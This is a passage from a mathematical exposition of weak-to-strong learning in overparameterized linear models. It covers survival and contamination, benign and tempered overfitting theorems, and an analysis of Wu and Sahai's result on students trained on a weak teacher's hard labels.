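a tenth of its typical size on the labelled inputs. The difference comes from the Gram matrix. Within the tail, a labelled input has a product of about 10 with itself but only about ±0.1 with any other input. The tail can therefore adjust the output on one labelled input with little effect elsewhere. This is also how a student can fit wrong labels without losing much accuracy, under conditions that the next section sets out.

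The features determine the implicit ridge κ, so changing κ requires changing the features or their scale. A penalty in the training objective, by contrast, can take any value. A later section compares the implicit ridge with an explicit penalty.

### Survival, contamination and accuracy

The retained share covers only the part of the student's output that follows the truth. To compute accuracy, we also need the size of the rest. Let t be the true output on a new input, scaled to have variance 1. For Gaussian features, the student's output on that input is

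$$S\,t + C\,g ,$$

where g is a Gaussian variable with variance 1, independent of t. Muthukumar and colleagues call S the survival and C the contamination, two notions that first appeared in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*.

If the truth lies in a single feature direction t, then $S = v_t$, and the contamination combines all the other directions:

$$C = \sqrt{\sum_{i \ne t} v_i^2}.$$

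Wu and Sahai extend the definition to a truth that combines several directions. If $v^*$ is the true weight vector in standardised units, with length 1, then $S = v \cdot v^*$ and $C = \sqrt{\|v\|^2 - S^2}$. In both cases the expected squared error is

$$(1 - S)^2 + C^2 .$$

The accuracy follows from a picture in the plane. Plot t on the horizontal axis and g on the vertical axis. Because the two are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the point (t, g) is equally likely to lie at any angle. Suppose that t is positive, so that the angle θ lies between −90° and 90°. The student is right if $S\cos\theta + C\sin\theta$ is positive, that is, if θ is greater than $-\arctan(S/C)$. The correct angles therefore run from $-\arctan(S/C)$ up to 90°, out of a range of 180°. The same holds for negative t, so

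$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{S}{C}\right).$$

A ratio of 0 gives 50% accuracy, a ratio of 1 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives about 97%. For large ratios the error is about $C/(\pi S)$, so a ratio ten times as high gives about a tenth of the errors. Student B in the first section has a ratio of 3 and an error of about 10%.

Accuracy depends only on the ratio of retained signal to contamination, so a student can lose most of the signal and still classify well if its contamination is much smaller than what remains. Suppose the tail has ten million directions of variance 0.0001, so κ = 1,000, and the 100 labels are the true outputs. The student retains only 0.09 of the signal, and its squared error is 0.83, not much better than the 1.0 it would get by always predicting 0. But its contamination is about 0.003, so it classifies 99% of inputs correctly. Muthukumar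 and colleagues prove that, for a range of variances, the classification error goes to zero as the training set grows, while the squared error approaches that of always predicting 0.

### Two teachers with the same accuracy

The retained share and the accuracy formula together show how much the location of the teacher's errors matters. The numbers below use the large-tail approximation $T = \kappa I$.

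The truth lies in one direction of variance 1. The tail has 10,000 directions of variance 0.001, so κ = 10, and the student trains on 100 soft weak labels. Both teachers have learned the true direction perfectly, but each adds an error of variance 1 to its output:

- **Teacher A's** error is spread over the tail.
- **Teacher B's** error lies in a second direction of variance 1.

Each teacher has a survival of 1 and a contamination of 1, so each is 75% accurate, and accuracy alone does not distinguish them.

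Teacher A's student retains 100/110, or about 0.909, of the signal. On the labelled inputs, A's error looks like random noise, and the student fits nearly all of it with the tail directions. The student's weights are a projection of the teacher's, and the projection keeps on average about 1% of the error's squared length (m divided by the 10,000 tail directions). The error has a variance of 1, so the contamination is √0.01, or 0.10. The ratio of signal to contamination is then 0.909/0.10, or about 9.1, which gives an accuracy of about 96%.

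Teacher B's student also retains 0.91 of the signal, but it retains the same fraction of the error because both directions have the same variance. The tail adds only about 0.01 to the contamination. The ratio of survival to contamination stays at 1, and the accuracy at 75%.

| | Either teacher | Student of A | Student of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Contamination | 1 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
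| Accuracy | 75% | 96% | 75% |
| Squared error | 1 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

In a random draw of 100 inputs, A's error overlaps with the true direction by chance, which shifts the survival of A's student by about 0.09 up or down but hardly changes its accuracy. If A's student also has the second high-variance direction that B's error occupies, a chance overlap of the same size with that direction raises the contamination to about 0.13. The accuracy then falls to about 95%, still 20 points above the teacher's.

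The lengths of the weight vectors explain the contrast. An output of variance 1 requires a weight vector of squared length 1 in a direction of variance 1, but 1,000 in the tail. Teacher A's weight vector therefore has a squared length of 1,001, of which the truth accounts for 1. The minimum-norm vector that fits all 100 of Teacher A's labels has a squared length of about 11. Teacher B's vector has a squared length of 2, and the minimum-norm fit to its labels reduces that only to about 1.8.

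The student of A makes small errors that are mostly not copied from its teacher. Its total contamination is 0.10, but it retains only about 0.01 along A's own error, so its tail output on new inputs is nearly uncorrelated with A's mistakes. The student of B, however, repeats its teacher's errors.

B's student also improves on its teacher in squared error, with a gain of about 0.17. But it gets no more answers right than the teacher, because shrinking the signal and the error by the same factor doesn't change the sign of any output. A student can therefore show a gain in squared error just because its outputs are smaller.

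A's error is harmless because the features have low variance along it, not because it is spread over the tail. The tail directions all have variance 0.001, so any direction that combines them also has variance 0.001, and the result would be the same if A's error lay in a single tail direction.

With hard labels, teacher A's student still outperforms teacher B's. Muthukumar and colleagues find that true hard labels multiply survival by $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, because the sign of a Gaussian variable is imperfectly correlated with the variable. The sign of teacher A's output is less closely correlated with the truth, so its factor is about 0.56. Contamination also falls, to about 0.08. A's student reaches about 95%, while B's still gets about 75%.

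Randomly flipped labels act much like A's errors. If a quarter of the true hard labels flip, the survival halves again, to about 0.36, and the contamination is about 0.09. The student is then about 92% accurate, although only 75% of its labels are correct. This agrees with the science-question test in the first section, where random errors did less harm than a linear teacher's errors.

What the student learns therefore depends on both the teacher's accuracy and how much variance the student's inputs have in the directions of the teacher's errors, even when the student, its features and the number of labels are fixed.

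### Equal variances

If this account is right, the difference between the two teachers should disappear when all the directions have the same variance. It does. By symmetry every direction then retains the same average share, which is m/d because the shares add up to m. (The formula with κ gives almost the same value if d is much larger than m.)

With 100 labels and 10,000 directions of equal variance, the student of either teacher has a survival of 0.01 and a contamination of about 0.14. The student's accuracy is 52%, compared with the teacher's 75%. Better labels would hardly help, since a student trained on the true soft labels would reach only about 53%. Muthukumar and colleagues likewise find in simulations that classification error rises as they add features of equal variance, even though the margin on the training data grows.

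Zeinalpour and Najafi conclude that no gain is possible with equal variances, because the student shrinks signal and error alike. For squared error the claim needs a qualification. On average, the projection keeps a fraction m/d of the squared length of any weight vector, and a short calculation then gives

$$E_{\text{student}} = \frac{m}{d}\, E_{\text{teacher}} + \left(1 - \frac{m}{d}\right) E_0 ,$$

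where $E_0$ is the squared error of always predicting 0. The student's error lies between the teacher's error and $E_0$, so the student improves only on a teacher that does worse than predicting 0. In the example both errors are 1, and the gain is zero whatever the number of labels. Shrinkage can rescue a very noisy teacher in this sense, but it doesn't make the student's signs more accurate than the teacher's.

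### A truth in the tail

The preference for high-variance directions can also make the student less accurate than its teacher. This happens when the roles in teacher A's case are swapped, so that the truth lies in a tail direction of variance 0.001 and the teacher's error lies in the direction of variance 1. The teacher is still 75% accurate, but the student retains 0.01 of the truth and 0.91 of the error, so its accuracy is barely above 50%.

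Even if it were trained on 100 exact true outputs, this student would retain only 0.01 of the truth. Its contamination would be about 0.13, partly from other tail directions and partly from a chance overlap with the high-variance direction, so its accuracy would be 52%. If the truth lay in the high-variance direction, 100 such labels would give an accuracy of more than 99%. A student that has the right feature can therefore learn from it only if the feature has enough variance for $m\lambda$ to be comparable with κ.

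The truth can also lie partly along the high-variance direction and partly along a tail direction, with standardised weights of, say, 0.8 and 0.6. A student trained on 100 correct soft labels then learns most of the high-variance part and almost none of the tail part, and its accuracy is about 80%. Accuracy stays near that level until the student has enough labels to learn the tail part as well. Wu and Sahai expect something like this mixed case in practice, since true directions rarely line up with the feature directions.

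## When fitting wrong labels does no harm

In the last section, a student fitted every one of its hard labels, a quarter of which were wrong, and still classified about 92% of new inputs correctly. Statisticians call this benign overfitting, which means that a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts nearly as well as the best linear model. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* which feature variances allow it for the minimum-norm interpolator. In their setting, each label is the true output plus random noise, $y_j = w^* \cdot x_j + \varepsilon_j$. The noise has mean zero for every input, and its variance here is $\sigma^2$.

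### Effective ranks and the theorem

Sort the variances from largest to smallest and remove the first k directions. Two numbers describe what remains:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i^2}.$$

These are the effective dimensions $d_\infty$ and $d_2$ from before, computed for the remaining directions only. Unless the remaining variances are all equal, $r_k$ is the smaller of the two.

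The theorem divides the directions at k\*, the smallest k for which $r_k \ge bm$, where b is a constant greater than 1. This condition means that the variances of the remaining directions add up to at least $bm\lambda_{k+1}$. By the formula for the retained share, $m\lambda/(m\lambda+\kappa)$, the student then keeps at most about $1/(1+b)$ of any signal along a remaining direction. So k\* is roughly the number of directions that the student learns substantially, and the others act as the tail.

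Fitting the noise then adds an amount of order

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{m} + \frac{m}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

to the expected squared error. Bartlett and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form, which differ only by constants and a factor for the confidence level. If k\* exceeds a certain fixed fraction of m, the noise costs at least a constant times $\sigma^2$, and overfitting is not benign.

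The first term is familiar from ordinary least squares, where estimating k weights from m noisy labels adds about $\sigma^2 k/m$ to the error. The second term comes from the tail. To fit the noise $\varepsilon_j$ in one label, the tail needs a coefficient of about $\varepsilon_j/\kappa$ on that input, where κ is the tail's total variance. On a new input, this adds $\varepsilon_j/\kappa$ times the product of the two inputs' tails, and that product has variance $\sum\lambda_i^2$. The m contributions together have variance

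$$m\,\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum \lambda_i^2}{\kappa^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{m}{R_{k^*}}.$$

The running example has one direction of variance 1, 10,000 directions of variance 0.001, and 100 labels. With every direction included, $r_0$ is 11, which is too small. Without the first direction, $r_1$ and $R_1$ are both 10,000, so k\* = 1 for any b up to 100. The two terms are 1/100 and 100/10,000, so the noise adds about $0.02\sigma^2$. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, but a direct calculation gives a similar figure, $0.018\sigma^2$. The student fits all of the noise in its labels, but less than 2% of the noise variance carries over to its predictions on new inputs.

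The tail must have many more directions than there are labels. Suppose there are $m = 100$ labels, and the tail's total variance stays at 10 but is divided among $D$ directions. For Gaussian features, the tail's part of the noise error is $\sigma^2 m/(D-m-1)$, ignoring the high-variance direction. This is $0.11\sigma^2$ with 1,000 tail directions, about $\sigma^2$ with 200, and $11\sigma^2$ with 110. With 110, there are barely enough directions to fit the labels, so the student needs very large weights.

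The theorem also bounds the error that shrinkage of the signal would cause even without noise. When $r_0$ is between 1 and m, this bound is of order $\|w^*\|^2 \lambda_1 \sqrt{r_0/m}$ at a fixed confidence level. For a true weight of 1 along the high-variance direction, that is 0.33, but the actual loss is only about 0.008 because the student retains 0.91 of the signal. A later theorem of Tsigler and Bartlett is much closer. Their theorem gives a loss of order $(\kappa/m\lambda)^2$, which is 0.01 here, plus the variance of any part of the true output that lies in the tail. Lecué and Shang (2023) restate and improve this theorem in *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property*, and conclude that benign overfitting depends on where the true weight vector lies among the feature directions as well as on the variances.

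### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Overfitting can also do limited harm. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three cases by what happens to a method's error as the number of noisy labels grows without limit. In the benign case, the error approaches the lowest possible value. In the tempered case, it settles at a higher but finite value, which in classification is still better than guessing. In the catastrophic case, squared error grows without bound, or classification accuracy falls to chance.

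For the interpolator, the retained shares from the last section determine which case applies. Write $s_i$ for the share of direction i. Mallinar and colleagues use a formula in which the noise adds

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{m - \sum_i s_i^2}$$

to the squared error. The formula comes from methods of statistical physics that they call nonrigorous, though it closely matches experiments. In the running example the squared shares add up to about 0.83 for the high-variance direction and 0.98 for the tail. The result is 1.81/98.2, or 0.018, in agreement with the direct calculation.

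The shares themselves always add up to m. If that total consists almost entirely of tiny shares, their squares add up to very little and the noise does hardly any harm. If it consists mostly of shares close to 1, the denominator is close to zero and the error explodes. One sequence of variances for each case follows, with i starting at 2:

| Overfitting | Variance of direction i | Error added by the noise as m grows |
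|---|---|---|
| Benign | $1/(i \log^2 i)$ | approaches 0 |
| Tempered | $1/i^2$ | approaches $\sigma^2$ |
| Catastrophic | $i^{-\log i}$ | grows without limit |

The tempered row belongs to a family with variances $i^{-\alpha}$, where α is above 1. When m is large, the squared shares sum to $(1 - 1/\alpha)m$, so the noise adds $(\alpha - 1)\sigma^2$. When α is 1.1, the noise adds $0.1\sigma^2$, and more labels don't reduce it.

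The benign row covers few cases. Bartlett and colleagues show that variances of the form $i^{-\alpha}\log^{-\beta}(i+1)$ are benign only if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$, so that their sum only just converges. Mallinar and colleagues know of no standard kernel, in a fixed input dimension, whose variances fall off so slowly. (A kernel is a similarity function that represents a set of features, often infinitely many.) The Laplace kernel is tempered, and the smoother Gaussian kernel is catastrophic.

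Benign overfitting is much less unusual when the number of features, d, is finite and grows with the number of labels, m. The variances may then fall off very quickly, provided that every direction also has a small extra variance. The number of features must grow faster than m, and the sum of the extra variances must be small compared with m, though not exponentially small. The running example has features of this kind, but whether a real student does is an empirical question. A fixed set of features can't keep meeting these conditions as labels are added, because m eventually approaches d.

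Mallinar and colleagues trained neural networks until they fit noisy image labels, and the overfitting looked tempered. As the training sets grew, the test error levelled off at a value that rose roughly one for one with the share of flipped labels. This is only indirect evidence about a linear student on pretrained features, because the datasets were of moderate size and the networks learned their features during training.

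### Classification when regression fails

All of this concerns squared error. A student that keeps only 9% of the signal can still classify well. The last section showed this for clean labels, and it can also be true when the labels are noisy.

In one example, the signal direction has variance 0.01, a million tail directions each have variance 0.00001, and the student fits 100 soft labels whose noise has the same variance as the true output. The implicit ridge κ is again 10, but mλ is only 1, so the student retains 1/11 of the signal, about 9%. Its squared error is about 0.83, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The contamination is about 0.0135, so the ratio of survival to contamination is 6.7 and the accuracy is about 95%. Without label noise, the accuracy would be about 97%.

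The theorem correctly classifies this case as a failure for squared error and shows why. With $r_0$ at about 1,000, k\* is 0 (for b up to 10) and $R_0$ is about 500,000, so the noise adds only about 0.0002. But $r_0/m$ is about 10, and it needs to be small for the student to preserve the signal. Multiplying all of the student's outputs by 11 would reduce the squared error to about 0.05.

Why does such heavy shrinkage do so little damage to accuracy? When κ is much larger than mλ, it divides the surviving signal and the contamination alike. The survival is about $m\lambda/\kappa$ and the contamination about $\sqrt{m(1+\sigma^2)\sum\lambda_i^2}\,/\kappa$, where the sum runs over the tail and the true output has variance 1. The ratio is

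$$\frac{S}{C} \approx \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)\sum_{\text{tail}} \lambda_i^2}},$$

in which κ no longer appears. Dividing a given total variance among more tail directions leaves κ unchanged but reduces the sum of squares, so accuracy improves while squared error stays poor.

Changing only the variance of the signal direction in this example produces three different outcomes:

| Variance of the signal direction | Survival | Squared error | Accuracy |
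|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.02 | over 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 95% |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 52% |

Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the same three outcomes occur in a model with only two levels of variance, discussed in the next section, as the number of labels goes to infinity. Depending on the variances, the interpolator succeeds at both tasks, succeeds only at classification, or fails at both. Random flips in the hard labels don't change which outcome occurs, as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. The flips slow the approach to perfect accuracy by at most a constant factor.

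### A teacher's errors are not random noise

A weak teacher's mistakes differ from the noise in these theorems because the teacher's label is a function of the input, so an input it mislabels gets the same wrong label every time. The classical proof shows where this matters.

Substituting $y = Xw^* + \varepsilon$ into the formula for the interpolator gives

$$\hat w - w^* = -(I - P)\,w^* + X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}\varepsilon, \qquad P = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}X,$$

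where P is the projection onto the row space of the labelled inputs. The first part is the signal that the student loses, and the second is the noise that it fits. The squared error contains the square of each part and a cross term between them. The proof treats the inputs as fixed and the noise as random. Since the noise has mean zero given the inputs, the cross term averages to zero. Since the noise is also independent from one label to the next, the average size of the second part depends only on $\sigma^2$ and the features. The bound with k\* and $R_{k^*}$ is a bound on this average.

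This step fails when the teacher is linear and gives soft labels. If the teacher's weights are $w^* + e$, the error in its labels is $\varepsilon = Xe$. Once the inputs are fixed, $\varepsilon$ is fixed too, so its mean is $Xe$ instead of zero. The cross term remains, and the second part becomes $Pe$, the projection of the teacher's weight error.

Averaging over the teacher's training data makes e random, but this doesn't repair the proof. All m weak labels share the same e, so their errors can't cancel as independent errors would.

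Independent noise with the same variance as the errors of the last section's two teachers would add about 0.02 to a student's squared error. Teacher A's errors added about as little, but teacher B's student had a squared error of 0.83, roughly forty times as much. If we applied the theorem alone, using the teacher's error rate as the noise level, we would conclude that B's labels were as harmless as A's.

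The theorem applies to a linear teacher's soft labels if we treat the teacher's weights as the truth and set the noise to zero. It then bounds the squared distance between the student's outputs and the teacher's, so a small bound guarantees imitation. For teacher B, whose weight vector has a squared length of 2, the bound is of order 0.7. For teacher A, the squared length is 1,001 and the bound is over 300, which is too large to guarantee imitation, so the student could still depart from its teacher.

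Hard labels cause a related difficulty even when they are all correct. For example, a true output of 0.3 gets the label 1, and the difference of 0.7 is a function of the input. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that this difference is correlated with the features, so the usual separation into signal and noise doesn't apply, and they calculate survival and contamination directly. The theorems on hard weak labels need a similar workaround.

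A teacher's error may also be a function that the student's linear model cannot express. Statisticians call regression misspecified when the best prediction isn't linear in the features. In *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022), Ohad Shamir found that the minimum-norm interpolator then generally converges to the wrong linear predictor, no matter how many labels it has.

His result concerns $\kappa_j$, the squared length of the tail part of input j. If the high-variance directions leave a residual $\rho_j$ on that input, fitting that residual with the tail adds about $\rho_j^2/\kappa_j$ to the squared length of the weights. The interpolator therefore behaves like weighted least squares, with the most weight on inputs with short tails. When the labels are linear apart from mean-zero noise, this weighting does no lasting harm, because the best predictor is the same under every weighting.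 In a misspecified problem, the best predictor depends on the weighting.

Suppose that, outside the tail, the student can only predict a constant. Half the inputs have label 1 and a squared tail length of 5, and the other half have label 0 and a squared tail length of 20. The best constant is 0.5, but the interpolator weights the two groups by 1/5 and 1/20, so its constant approaches 0.8. If all the tails have nearly the same length, as for the Gaussian features in the examples above, this particular bias disappears.

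### Other norms and other data

Gradient descent leads to the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm, but other training methods tend to minimise other norms. In some settings Adam, a widely used optimiser, approaches the interpolator whose largest weight is as small as possible. Several papers from 2026 are about whether such interpolators also overfit benignly. Their results still rely on the assumption that label noise is independent of the inputs, so they do not cover a teacher's errors either.

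Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, consider the norms $\left(\sum_i |w_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$. The Euclidean norm has p = 2, and the largest absolute weight is the limit as p goes to infinity. They prove that benign overfitting is possible for every p above 1, for independent features whose distributions have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. In the simplest version, the truth lies in a few high-variance directions and the tail has D directions of variance $s^2$. For p of at least 2, the main requirement is

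$$s^2 D^{2/q} \ll m \ll D, \qquad \text{where } \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1.$$

For the Euclidean norm, the left side is the implicit ridge κ. In the running example, the requirement is then 10 ≪ 100 ≪ 10,000, which is reasonably well satisfied. For the norm associated with Adam, the left side is 100,000, far more than the 100 labels. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so this doesn't prove that such a student would fail. But a tail that is harmless under gradient descent may do harm under another optimiser.

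*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) gives error bounds for all finite exponents q above 1. One version of the result needs only mild conditions on the moments of the features.

When p = 1, the interpolator minimises the sum of the absolute weights and behaves differently. For Gaussian features of equal variance and a truth that involves few of them, earlier work had found that noise adds about $\sigma^2/\log(d/m)$ to the error. This goes to zero extremely slowly. With 10,000 features and 100 labels, it is still about $0.22\sigma^2$. Kur and Pathak recover this rate by a geometric argument that avoids the usual comparison theorems for Gaussian variables, but their features are still Gaussian. This restriction seems to be essential, since Barzilai and Shamir show that the error can grow in proportion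 to $\log m$ if each feature is a random sign times a constant.

The Euclidean result depends much less on the shape of the distribution. Lecué and Shang obtain the same rate as in the Gaussian case for features and noise with far heavier tails. They need roughly $\log m$ finite moments for the features and slightly more than four for the noise.

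## A student that succeeds on labels close to random guessing

The theorems on benign overfitting assume that label errors average to zero for every input, but a teacher's errors don't. Wu and Sahai (ICLR 2025) avoid this assumption by calculating survival and contamination directly for a student trained on a linear teacher's hard labels. In their model, as the number of true labels, n, grows, the teacher's accuracy can tend to 50% while the student's tends to 100%, even though the student could copy the teacher exactly. Their theorem also states when the student fails, but that part does not seem to hold as printed.

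### Two levels of variance

In the model every quantity is a power of n. There are d features, and s of the feature directions, the favoured ones, have a higher variance than the rest. The features are scaled so that their total variance is d, and the favoured directions together account for a fraction a of it:

$$d = n^p, \qquad s = n^r, \qquad a = n^{-q}.$$

Dividing the variance equally within each group gives

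$$\lambda_F = \frac{ad}{s} \approx n^{\,p-q-r}, \qquad \lambda_U = \frac{(1-a)d}{d-s} \approx 1$$

for a favoured direction and a tail direction respectively. The exponents satisfy p > 1, so that there are more features than true labels, and 0 ≤ r < 1. They also satisfy 0 < q < p − r, which makes the favoured variance larger than the tail variance. The sum q + r appears in nearly every formula below, so write Q for it. A larger Q means that the favoured directions stand out less.

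The teacher and student each have their own exponents, and a subscript w marks the teacher's. The teacher's favoured directions are a subset of the student's, and the same holds for their tail directions. The shared directions differ only in scale, so the student can represent any linear teacher by rescaling its weights. The true label is the sign of the input's coordinate along a single direction that both models favour.

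The example in this section has exponents (p, q, r) = (2, 0.7, 0.6) for the student and (1.8, 0.9, 0.6) for the teacher. With n = 100, these are the features:

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 3,981 | 10,000 |
| Favoured directions | 15 | 15 |
| Variance of a favoured direction | 4.2 | 26.5 |
| Variance of a tail direction | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The teacher fits n true hard labels with the minimum-norm interpolator. It then labels $m = n^u$ new inputs, with u > 1, and the student fits those hard labels the same way. For example, when n = 100 and u = 1.2, the student has 251 weak labels.

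### What the student learns from true labels

Suppose first that the student trains on the n true labels. The tail's total variance κ is about d, so the retained share of the signal depends on

$$\mu_n = \frac{n\lambda_F}{\kappa} \approx n^{1-Q}.$$

If Q is below 1, the share tends to 1 and the problem is easy. If Q is above 1, the share is about $\mu_n$, which tends to 0, so the student can succeed only if the contamination shrinks faster than the survival.

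Contamination has two sources. Each of the other favoured directions overlaps with the labels by chance, by about $1/\sqrt n$, and the student retains a share $\mu_n$ of that overlap. Together these directions contribute about $\mu_n\sqrt{s/n}$. The tail, which fits most of every label, adds about $\sqrt{n/d}$ to the output on a new input. Constants don't affect the exponents, so

$$\frac{S}{C} \approx \frac{\mu_n}{\mu_n\sqrt{s/n} + \sqrt{n/d}} .$$

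Without the tail term the ratio would be $\sqrt{n/s} = n^{(1-r)/2}$. Without the favoured term it would be

$$\mu_n\sqrt{d/n} = n^{\,1-Q+(p-1)/2} = n^{\tau/2}, \qquad \tau = p + 1 - 2Q.$$

The larger contamination term determines the ratio, which is therefore of order $n^{\min\{1-r,\,\tau\}/2}$. Since r is below 1, the student succeeds if τ is positive, and its accuracy falls to chance if τ is negative.

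Wu and Sahai's theorem on true labels has the same threshold, but its formula for the error rate contains $n^{\tau}$ where this calculation gives $n^{\tau/2}$ or less. The ratio above comes from the paper's proof sketch, so the printed exponent is probably a mistake. The difference changes the error rate at any finite n. With τ = 0.4 and n = 10,000, a ratio of $n^{\tau}$ would give an error of about 0.8%, and $n^{\tau/2}$ would give about 5%.

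We can check this against their result for many classes, where the student succeeds with $k = n^t$ classes if t < min{1 − r, τ}. *Precise Asymptotic Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models* (2023), an earlier paper by the same authors, finds that having k classes divides the survival by k and the contamination by $\sqrt k$, at least when k is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. The ratio of survival to contamination is therefore divided by $\sqrt k = n^{t/2}$. If the ratio starts at $n^{\tau/2}$, it keeps growing as long as t < τ, which agrees with the theorem. If it started at $n^{\tau}$, it would keep growing up to t = 2τ.

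(The condition τ > 0 is the same as Q < (p + 1)/2, the upper limit under which *Generalization for multiclass classification with overparameterized linear models* (2022) bounds contamination in this two-level model.)

### The theorem on weak labels

For a student trained on m = $n^u$ hard weak labels, the theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The true label depends on a single favoured direction, and the teacher's features are a rescaled subset of the student's, as described above.
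- The teacher retains a vanishing share of the signal from its n labels, so $Q_w > 1$.
- The student retains a vanishing share from its m labels, so $u < Q$.
- There are not too many weak labels: $u < \tfrac12\,(p + 1 + Q - Q_w)$.

Under these conditions, the theorem states that the student's error tends to

$$0 \ \text{ if } u > Q_w - \min\{1-r,\ \tau\}, \qquad \tfrac12 \ \text{ if } u < Q_w - \min\{1-r,\ \tau\}.$$

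The result on true labels implies that the teacher's error tends to one half if $\tau_w = p_w + 1 - 2Q_w$ is negative. The paper's main result is that the student can succeed even when this happens.

Wu and Sahai include the last assumption for technical reasons and believe it is essentially tight. It never rules out a success. The limit is the average of Q and $p + 1 - Q_w$. The student can succeed at some u below Q only if $p + 1 - Q - Q_w$ is positive. The average is then larger than Q, so u < Q already guarantees the condition. If the quantity is negative, the theorem predicts failure for every u below Q, and the assumption only limits the range in which failure is proved. The effective upper limit on m is therefore $n^Q$, beyond which the student retains most of the signal along favoured directions and the calculation changes.

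The same limit rules out finding the favoured directions from the inputs alone. Principal component analysis, the standard method for estimating high-variance directions, fails to recover them when u < Q.

A student sometimes succeeds on weak labels even though it would fail on the true labels its teacher was trained on. One example has parameters (2, 0.95, 0.6) for the student and (1.4, 0.9, 0.4) for the teacher. Here $\tau = -0.1$, so n true labels leave the student at chance. The teacher also tends to chance, since $\tau_w = -0.2$. Yet the student succeeds with $n^u$ of the teacher's labels for any u between 1.4 and 1.55, because the larger number of labels outweighs their poor quality.

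### Where the threshold comes from

Let $w$ be the direction that determines the teacher's labels, scaled to length 1, and let $w_1$ be its component along the true direction. The labels are all correct when $w_1 = 1$ and close to random when $w_1$ is close to 0.

With m labels the share retained along a favoured direction is $\mu_m = m\lambda_F/\kappa \approx n^{u-Q}$. The labels contain the true signal only in proportion to $w_1$, so the survival is about $\mu_m w_1$. The contamination terms are as before, with m in place of n:

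- Chance overlaps between the labels and the student's other favoured directions add about $\mu_m\sqrt{s/m}$.
- The tail, which fits most of every label, adds about $\sqrt{m/d}$.

The student could also retain the teacher's errors, but these add less. Along the teacher's other favoured directions, the errors are chance overlaps from its own n labels. Together they are about $\sqrt{s_w/n}$ times the size of $w_1$, and this ratio tends to zero. Along the tail, the student retains about m/d of the teacher's error, which is less than the $\sqrt{m/d}$ that the tail adds anyway. So although the student fits nearly all of the teacher's mistakes on the m inputs, it reproduces very few of them on other inputs.

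For the student to succeed, the survival has to outgrow both terms:

$$w_1 \gg \sqrt{s/m} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_m w_1 \gg \sqrt{m/d}.$$

The published threshold follows from $w_1 \approx n^{(1-Q_w)/2}$, which is the teacher's weight on the true feature divided by the length of its whole weight vector. The condition on favoured directions becomes $(1-Q_w)/2 > (r-u)/2$, or

$$u > Q_w - (1-r).$$

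The condition on the tail becomes $u - Q + (1-Q_w)/2 > (u-p)/2$, or

$$u > Q_w - (p + 1 - 2Q) = Q_w - \tau.$$

Together they give the minimum in the theorem. If the student trained on m true labels instead, $w_1$ would be 1, and the tail condition would be u > 2Q − p. The weak labels raise this lower bound on u by $Q_w - 1$.

Most of the proof makes these estimates rigorous. Earlier analyses of classification in this model all assumed labels that depend on a single feature direction, but the teacher's labels depend on thousands, even when the true label depends on one. Wu and Sahai use an exact formula for the inverse of the Gram matrix to separate the few favoured directions from the rest, then bound the remaining random terms.

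### One case in numbers

In the example, Q is 1.3 and $Q_w$ is 1.5. Both τ and 1 − r are 0.4, so the threshold is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. The upper limits are 1.3 and 1.4, so the theorem gives success for u between 1.1 and 1.3.

The teacher has $\tau_w = -0.2$, and its ratio of survival to contamination is of order $n^{-0.1}$. This tends to zero, but slowly. Ignoring constants, the teacher is still about 62% accurate at n = 10,000, and it takes 100 million true labels for its accuracy to fall to 55%. (The teacher gets worse with more labels because its number of features grows too.)

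At u = 1.2, the estimates behind the theorem give these powers of n for the student:

| Part of the student's output | Size | Exponent of n |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | $\mu_m w_1$ | −0.10 − 0.25 = −0.35 |
| Contamination, other favoured directions | $\mu_m\sqrt{s/m}$ | −0.10 − 0.30 = −0.40 |
| Contamination, tail | $\sqrt{m/d}$ | −0.40 |

The ratio grows only as $n^{0.05}$. Again ignoring constants, it is 1.6 at n = 10,000, which gives an accuracy of about 82%, and 2.0 at n = 1,000,000, which gives about 85%. An accuracy of 95% would need a ratio of 6.3, and therefore an n of about $10^{16}$. The theorem's transition from 50% to 100% holds in the limit, and an experiment of realistic size would show nothing like it.

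### The teacher's weight on the true direction

The value of $w_1$ in this derivation doesn't agree with the teacher's accuracy, because Wu and Sahai take the label direction to be the teacher's weight vector divided by its length. The teacher's label is the sign of its output, and each weight affects the output in proportion to the standard deviation of its feature. The labels therefore depend on the direction of the vector of standardised weights $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,w_i$. The component of this direction along the truth is $S/\sqrt{S^2 + C^2}$, where $S$ and $C$ are the teacher's values. For a teacher whose accuracy tends to chance, this component is about $n^{\tau_w/2}$.

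In the example, $w_1$ is then of order $n^{-0.1}$, the same as the teacher's ratio of survival to contamination, and not $n^{-0.25}$. In general the corrected value is larger, because the teacher's favoured directions have more variance than its tail. For a teacher that tends to chance, the two conditions become

$$u > 2Q_w - p_w - \min\{1-r,\ \tau\}.$$

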